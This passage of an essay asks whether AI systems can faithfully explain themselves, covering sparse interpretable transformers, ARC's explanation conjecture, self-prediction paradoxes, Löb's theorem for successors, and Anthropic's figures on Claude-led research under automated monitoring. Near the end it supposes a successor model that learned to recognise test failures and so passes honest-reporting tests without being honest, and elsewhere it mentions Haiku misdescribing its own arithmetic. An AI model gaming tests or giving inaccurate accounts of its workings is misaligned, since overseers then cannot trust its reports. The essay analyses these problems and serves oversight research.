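OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the tangle during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, which removes the corresponding connections. After each training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept nearly all the connections at first, then gradually fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

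The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model did depend on it.

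The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit responds to any quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the quotation has to close.

Another circuit tracks whether one Python list is inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The complete model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The explanation predicted an error that nobody had noticed, which is better evidence for it than its plausibility.

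Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The simplified account omits another 59 components, which have 1,217 more connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one by one, which is not true of dense models.

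### The price of a tidy network

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. If a model's total size is fixed, setting more of its weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but also makes it less capable.

The trade-off between capability and interpretability improves with scale. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. In a larger model, those weights can be spread across more possible connections, so each unit has fewer nonzero connections on average. But they have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect sparse models of this kind will probably never approach the efficiency of dense ones, although better software and training methods could reduce the computation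 they need.

Closing a quotation therefore doesn't require a large, tangled circuit, but avoiding one is expensive. A developer who wants the most capability for a given budget will choose the dense model. It is unknown whether harder tasks can also be done without such a circuit, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

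One way to avoid this drawback would be to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its internal activity and that of a dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, then used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

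Sparsity alone does not make a model better at explaining itself. These sparse models only predict code and can't answer questions about themselves. But smaller circuits could yield more reliable answers for the kind of training Li and colleagues used, in which a model learns to describe its own computations from the results of interpretability experiments.

### When a simple model does as well

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without evidence. She says developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

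An interpretable model avoids unfaithful explanations because its explanation is the calculation itself. Suppose a model adds points for age and previous convictions to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The list of points is a complete account of the prediction, and the defendant can check whether the court used the right age.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar case and argues that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If nobody has tried, the success of an opaque model is not evidence that the task needs one. A simple formula can also be a black box if its owner keeps it secret. The article counts proprietary models as black boxes, including one that Google used in place of the US government's air-quality index during California's 2018 wildfires.

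The argument is strongest when the inputs already have clear meanings, as ages and convictions do. The inputs to a language model are words whose meaning depends on context, and the model has to do thousands of different tasks with them. Nobody has built a points system that can translate a novel or repair a program. The work on sparse models, which is the kind of attempt Rudin asks for, also revealed a large drawback, which is evidence of a real trade-off in language models, at least with current methods.

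Her argument still limits what we can conclude from the success of opaque models. A bank might use a language model to decide on loans because it already has one, even though a short formula would predict repayment just as well. In that case, the gap between capability and explanation would come from the bank's choice of tool.

### Learning from AlphaZero afterwards

If people can't build an interpretable system, they may still be able to learn from an opaque one. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from its network and used positions that illustrated them to teach four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving positions of this kind.

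Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn. If so, it is hard to explain partly because it uses concepts people haven't learned yet.

The study is small, and its participants were among the people best prepared to learn a new chess idea. Chess also makes such teaching unusually easy, because a position fits on one board and a strong program can check the answer. A grandmaster who finds the right move may be no better than AlphaZero at saying why it is right. The test measured whether the players had learned a skill from the program, which can happen without anyone describing that skill accurately in words.

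The teaching also came long after the capability, since AlphaZero had mastered chess by 2017 and the study appeared in 2023. The study narrowed the gap between AlphaZero's play and people's understanding of it, but AlphaZero itself still gives no explanations. A six-year delay does no harm when a program only plays chess, but if developers replaced a system every few months, explanations would arrive after most people had stopped using it.

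### Can explanation keep pace with training?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which devised the SmartVault example, hopes that explanation can keep up with capability. It conjectures that whatever training finds has an explanation, and that finding the explanation takes about as much computation as the training did. ARC's *Competing with sampling* treats an explanation as a formal description of a network's structure that helps an algorithm predict how the network will behave. Such a description could be as long as the network and just as unreadable to people.

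Such a description would be most useful for rare events. Suppose a system causes a disaster only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸, and random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

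If you estimate a network's average output by running it on *n* random inputs, the expected squared error is *V*/*n*, where *V* is the variance of the output. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the claim that every network has a reasonably short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the average at least as accurately in about the same computing time. The algorithm must deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

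An explanation could keep pace with a network's capability if a second process tracked the training and built the explanation as the network developed. If this process cost as much as the training, the developer would pay twice as much as for training alone. Tracking the training may be necessary because the network's structure could be hidden in the finished weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by an ARC researcher, points out that most cryptographers think it possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, studying them afterwards would be hopeless.

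ARC has tested its ideas on very small networks. Its *AlgZoo* describes networks that read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second largest. After analysing three of them, the researchers used what they learned to build better networks by hand.

| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy after training | ARC's understanding | Accuracy of hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full | 100% |
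| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial | 99% |

With two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, the second largest is the smaller one. The 10-weight network gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁. The coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive, and their values depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the network answers correctly. In the other two, the coefficients need to be almost equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

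ARC also checks whether an explanation relies on too much coincidence. It measures how surprising the explanation's facts are in bits, counting one bit for a fact with a one-in-two chance of being true. Here, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in the four regions adds 4, and the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions adds 22. ARC's standard for full understanding is that the total be no more than the amount of optimisation that went into the network, and 40 bits plausibly meets it.

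Checking every region becomes impractical for longer sequences because the number of regions grows exponentially. In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out what five of the 16 hidden units do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC could not turn its partial account into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC says that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

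ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights, for which it has an algorithm that estimates average outputs more efficiently than sampling does. But the conjecture matters for networks that have learned something. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying learned structure, and "continued failure will be a huge red flag". In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August talk, ARC's vice-president of research still describes matching sampling on the tiny trained networks as surprisingly difficult (Hilton, 2026).

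These results don't refute the conjecture, since an explanation can exist before anyone knows how to find it. But they give little support to the claim that explanation can keep pace with capability in practice. Training a network with 432 weights takes very little computation, yet several researchers have tried to explain one without success.

Even if ARC succeeded, a person might not understand the explanation, and the system might be unable to put it into words. The conjecture is therefore compatible with Christiano and colleagues' earlier warning that a system that explains itself may require far more resources to train than one that only predicts, because that warning was about explanations people can follow. ARC's programme could make a system's behaviour predictable without closing the gap between what the system can do and what it can explain about itself.

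### Is understanding soon spent on capability?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, is more pessimistic. In a 2023 essay, he predicted that anyone who saw in detail how language models work would find a mess of makeshift methods. In his view, understanding these methods well enough to direct the system safely would also show people how to make it faster and more reliable. He expects the inefficiencies to be easier to spot than the changes that would make the system safe. Developers would then use each gain in understanding to build a more capable system, which people would have to understand all over again.

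ARC's small networks support part of this argument. All three hand-built networks are more accurate than the trained ones, and a partial understanding of the 432-weight network was enough to design a better one. In that case, capability improved before the full explanation came, as Soares would expect. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the hand-built network has 22 hidden units and the trained one has 16.

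The sparse models are evidence against Soares's assumption that a tidier system is more capable. Forcing a network to be tidy made it far less efficient, perhaps because a dense network benefits from using the same units for many purposes. Kumar and colleagues agree with Soares on this point because they think fractured representations harm generalisation and learning. Their skull networks show that an orderly network is easier to modify usefully, but they have not shown that untangling a large model would improve its performance.

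The amount of understanding researchers need also depends on their purpose. To find out whether a model's explanation omits a hint, they need to know only that the hint changed the answer. To improve the model by redesigning it, they would need a much more detailed account of its methods. Soares's argument is therefore more convincing for complete explanations than for limited checks.

Developers can use their understanding to improve a system without widening the gap between capability and explanation. ARC knows how its hand-built networks work because it designed them, so their extra accuracy came with an explanation. If developers instead use an insight to train a larger opaque model, that model may perform more tasks but faithfully explain only the same share of them, in which case the number it can't explain grows.

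Whether Soares is right about the whole field depends on how much capability comes from developers understanding their models. So far, developers have improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more data, which requires little knowledge of how the models work internally. While that continues, the gap between capability and explanation can widen whether or not interpretability succeeds, and withholding interpretability research would do little to slow it. His concern would become more serious if scaling stopped working and developers had to study their models to improve them.

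## Can any system fully understand itself or a successor it builds?

Even if researchers found a cheap way to train orderly networks, self-explanation might still face limits that no design could remove. Mathematicians and philosophers have identified several such limits on what a system can work out about itself or other systems. Each applies only under exact conditions, and they usually don't rule out a true account of why a system did one particular thing.

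### A program can contain its own code

A program can contain a complete description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. This follows from Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which he proved in 1938. For every computable function *f*(*x*, *y*), there is a program *e* whose output on any input *y* is *f*(*e*, *y*). So whatever a program can compute from another program's code, some program can compute from its own.

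The trick is to use one piece of text twice. Consider this instruction:

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes it out again in full. The phrase is used twice, first as a command and then as the text to copy, so it doesn't need to contain a copy of itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own code this way a quine.

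A language model doesn't need the trick, since an engineer could give it a file of its own weights. But a system can have a complete description of itself without understanding it. ARC's researchers had all 432 weights of their largest network and still couldn't account for its accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku could likewise have access to all its weights and still wrongly claim that it adds numbers by carrying the 1.

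The theorem also concerns fixed code, not the changing contents of a machine's memory. A machine with a million bits of memory can't hold a separate million-bit copy of its current state in that memory, but it can keep a record of selected earlier events, which is what it needs to explain something it has already done.

### Why Rice's theorem rules out less than it seems to

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints "95". Take any program *Q*, and write a new one that runs *Q* without printing anything and then prints "95". The new program prints "95" exactly when *Q* eventually stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing had already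 proved that no program can do this.

It may still be possible to prove what a particular AI system will do. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but a proof about one program can use that program's special features, as ARC's proof for parts of its 10-weight network did. A checker can also avoid mistakes if it is allowed to answer "don't know" sometimes.

The theorem also does not apply to a system that accepts inputs of limited length and always stops. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 200 tokens. A checker could in principle run the model on all of them, though this would take far more computation than anyone could ever carry out. Explaining a single answer is easier, because the computation has finished and researchers can record or repeat every step.

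### Predictions that defeat themselves

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine can't fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, identify three arguments for this claim. Two concern practical limits, such as a machine's inability to hold enough information about itself. The third, which draws on Kurt Gödel's work, is that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of the information it has at that time. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a computer that returns an error message to all such questions, which would make its response easy to predict.

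They find a better argument in later work by Donald MacKay, a British brain researcher, and others. It has four steps:

1. A predictor must write down *P*, either 0 or 1, as its prediction of a machine's later action *A*. The prediction is correct if *P* = *A*.
2. The machine receives *P* before it acts.
3. The machine always does the opposite of what it receives, so *A* = 1 − *P*.
4. A correct prediction would therefore need *P* = 1 − *P*, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this.

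More knowledge or computing power doesn't help the predictor, because the equation still has no solution. The problem doesn't require free will, since a very simple circuit can reverse its input.

The machine's action is still predictable to someone who keeps the prediction private. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. An outsider who knows this can correctly predict that the machine will choose 1. The predictor can work this out too, but if it wrote down 1, the machine would choose 0. Takács makes the stronger claim that the paradox shows determinism is self-contradictory, but the outsider's correct prediction counts against this.

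The predictor and the machine can also be the same system. Suppose a user asks a language model, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" and allows only "yes" or "no". If the model answers "no", the correct answer was "yes", and if it answers "yes", the correct answer was "no", so no training can make it answer correctly.

MacKay applied the idea to people in a 1960 article in the journal *Mind*, and *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960) gives a shorter version. He imagined a scientist who shows a man a description of the man's own brain. If it describes how the brain controls breathing, reading it may change the man's breathing, but the scientist can allow for that. Suppose that a man who reads that he takes *r* breaths a minute will then take 12 + *r*/4. A description that gives 12 will be wrong, because he will then take 15, but one that gives 16 will be correct.

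MacKay thought no such allowance was possible for the part of the brain that takes in the description. That part would already have to be in the state that reading the description was supposed to produce. He concluded that even an accurate description is not "the truth" for the man, because he would make it out of date by believing it. Rummens and Cuypers find this idea of truth implausible because it counts a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not the man learned of it, even though learning of it can affect what he does. They also point out that some self-referring predictions have solutions. For example, if a machine always does what it is told it will do, any prediction it is given will be correct.

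Allowing chance removes some of the contradictions. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) starts from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis. The method isn't itself computable, so its hypotheses leave out any world that contains a predictor as powerful as itself. The paper addresses this with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device. The oracle may answer at random when either definite answer would be wrong. If it gives the contrary machine 0 or 1 with equal probability, the machine's action is equally random, and 50 per cent is the correct forecast. This works because the machine receives only the random answer and not the forecast, since it could respond to a forecast of 50 per cent by always choosing 1.

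### Explaining an action afterwards

These arguments depend on the prediction reaching the system before it acts. An explanation given afterwards can't change the action it explains. After choosing 1, the contrary machine could report that it had received a 0 and that its rule is to do the opposite. That explanation would be true and complete, even though nobody could have given the machine a correct prediction of its action beforehand. A note in MacKay (1970), *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, mentions this difference between predicting an action and explaining it afterwards, and credits it to the physicist Arthur Eddington, among others.

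The explanation may change what the system does next. If researchers had convinced one of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers that she had chosen the stockings on the right because of their position, she might have chosen differently the next day. The explanation of her first choice would still be true, but if she had generalised it to "I always choose the pair on the right", her reaction could have made that statement false. Few systems act against their own descriptions, and there is no sign that this caused Haiku's false account of addition.

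### How much fits into 200 tokens?

Another possible limit is the length of the explanation. Suppose a model writes an explanation of 200 tokens, choosing each from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each choice carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so the whole explanation carries at most about 3,300 bits. Ordinary sentences carry much less, because grammar and sense rule out most sequences of tokens.

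Compare this with the state of a large model that has 80 layers and holds a list of 8,192 numbers at each layer, with 16 bits for each number. For every token it processes, the state is

80 × 8,192 × 16 = 10,485,760 bits

or about 3,200 times as much as the explanation can carry. To write out the state for a single token in full, the model would need about 631,000 tokens of text. It would also pass through a new state of the same size while writing each of those tokens, so an attempt to describe all its states would fall further behind with every word.

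A short text therefore can't report every detail of an arbitrary state of this size. Most of the detail is redundant, however. Each layer adds to the list from the layer before, so neighbouring lists have much in common, and many small changes to the numbers would not alter the answer. The state also follows from the weights and the prompt, so anyone with a copy of the model could recreate all 10.5 million bits by running it on the same prompt under the same conditions. Naming the model and the prompt is therefore a complete description of the state in one sense, but it doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

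A useful explanation picks out what made a difference. Reporting whether a hint changed an answer takes one bit. Naming one of the 30 million features in the replacement model for Haiku takes about 25 bits, so an efficient code of 3,300 bits could name about 130 features. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing quotation marks has only nine connections, so a short paragraph can describe it.

The length of an explanation becomes a problem when an action results from thousands of small influences, none of which matters much alone. A model's explanation could then accurately describe many weak influences favouring the same action and name the strongest few, but it couldn't list them all. Finding out how often capable models act this way requires experiments, because counting bits can't settle it.

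### A theorem about simpler models

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) tries to prove general limits on how far people can simplify a model. Rao treats an explanation as a function *g* that imitates the model *f* and is simple enough for people to interpret. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function.

Under Rao's central theorem, if *K*(*g*) is less than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, *g* must give a different output from *f* on at least one input. This is because if *g* matched *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* couldn't be more complex.

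One wrong output among 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts might never matter, so it is important to know how quickly the error falls as the explanation gets longer. Rao calls a model α-compressible if an explanation with an error of at most δ never needs more than a constant times δ^(−α) bits. Halving the permitted error doubles this limit if α is 1 and multiplies it by eight if α is 3.

Rao also considers functions whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate. Such a function can always be explained by dividing its inputs into small cells and listing one value for each cell. With ten divisions per input, this takes 100 values for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. Rao infers that models with many inputs are especially hard to explain, but there is often a shorter explanation than the grid. For example, a weighted sum of ten inputs needs only ten weights. Rao also states a minimum error for short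 explanations of these functions. As written, it can't hold for all of them, because a constant function meets the condition and has a very short exact explanation.

Rao argues from such results that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. This conclusion depends on Kolmogorov complexity being a good measure of what people can follow, which AlphaZero gives reason to doubt. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so a program containing the rules, the training procedure and a seed for its random choices could in principle reproduce its weights. That program would be far shorter than the list of weights, but people who had it still wouldn't understand AlphaZero's play. Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't account for running time, and this program would have to repeat all of AlphaZero's training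 before its first move.

The theorem also only requires *g* to match the model's outputs, which doesn't make it a faithful account of how the model produces them. If Haiku always added correctly, the claim that it carries the 1 would count as a perfect explanation of its sums, even if it used another method. A faithful account of one decision, meanwhile, doesn't have to match the model's outputs on every other input. Rao agrees that explanations limited to a region of inputs can be much simpler than those of the whole model.

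### Trusting a successor

A system that designs a more capable successor also can't work out in detail what that successor will do. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how the system could still reason reliably about a successor far more intelligent than itself. "Vingean" refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

The online encyclopaedia entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves. If they could have, they could have played as well as it did. But they knew how it searched through possible moves, which justified the more abstract belief that it would play to win and do it effectively.

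The logical version of the problem is harder. Suppose a system will build a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe. It doesn't know what those actions will be, so it can't check them one by one and has to prove a general statement: for every action *a*, if the successor takes *a*, then *a* is safe. Suppose also that the successor takes an action only after proving it safe, using the same rules of proof as the original system. The original must then prove that any action its own rules can prove safe is in fact safe.

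In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that limits what a set of rules can prove about its own reliability. If a sufficiently powerful set of rules can prove "if these rules prove *S*, then *S* is true" for a given statement *S*, it can already prove *S*. Rules that could prove their own reliability for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

A system can avoid the problem by building a successor that reasons with weaker rules, but the rules would then get weaker with each generation. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) describe a similar asymmetry in higher-order logic, a formal language for computer-checked proofs. An extra assumption about very large infinite sets lets an outer version of the logic justify trust in an inner version, but the inner version can't use the same assumption. They extended their method so that this reasoning can be repeated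 several times when verifying that a system that replaces itself always satisfies some safety property.

A system that can't prove its rules reliable can still correctly report which rule it used, so Löb's theorem doesn't limit self-explanation in the ordinary sense. People can likewise explain how they reached a conclusion without proving that their reasoning is always sound.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that a system should prove every change it makes to itself, so that its properties can be proved as it changes. This is compatible with Rice's theorem because a checker can reject every change that lacks a proof, including some that are safe. The system could also find or check a proof without understanding its successor. But someone has to state the required property formally, which is far easier for "never writes to this file" than for "never misleads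 a user". Proofs about trained networks are also hard to find, as ARC's work on tiny networks shows.

### Building successors by trial and measurement

Developers of language models change the data or the training method, train a model, test it and keep what works. They don't prove that the next model will be safe or capable. An AI system could work the same way without understanding itself, and AI systems already do a growing share of this work.

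In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). "Led" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at that level or above. None of the measured areas had reached AL5.

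Anthropic compiled these figures about itself from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be evaluating work done by AI. The company also says it has not reached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems could independently contribute to increasingly capable successors.

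The index measures who does the work, so it doesn't show whether Claude understands itself better than it did in February. But if the figures are roughly right, AI systems came to lead a quarter of this work when nobody had shown that they could faithfully explain most of what they do. This is some evidence that AI research can advance without much self-understanding, at least while people supervise it.

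Measurement is weakest for rare failures. A candidate successor that makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 decisions would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing 30,000 independent tests without one. This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the successor behaves the same way in both. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August. At that scale, the same failure rate would mean more than 100,000 serious mistakes a month.

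Developers can keep checking a model after it is in use, but people can review only a small part of what it does. According to Mint, an automated monitor examined every action by Anthropic's agents and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

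Self-understanding would help a system most when tests can't distinguish between possible successors. Suppose two possible successors both report their failed experiments honestly in every test. One does so because it represents the failure and states it, while the other has learned to recognise the kinds of failure in the tests. A system that knew what made its own reports honest could look for the same mechanism in each successor. Without that knowledge, it would have to keep inventing new kinds of failure until one exposed the difference.
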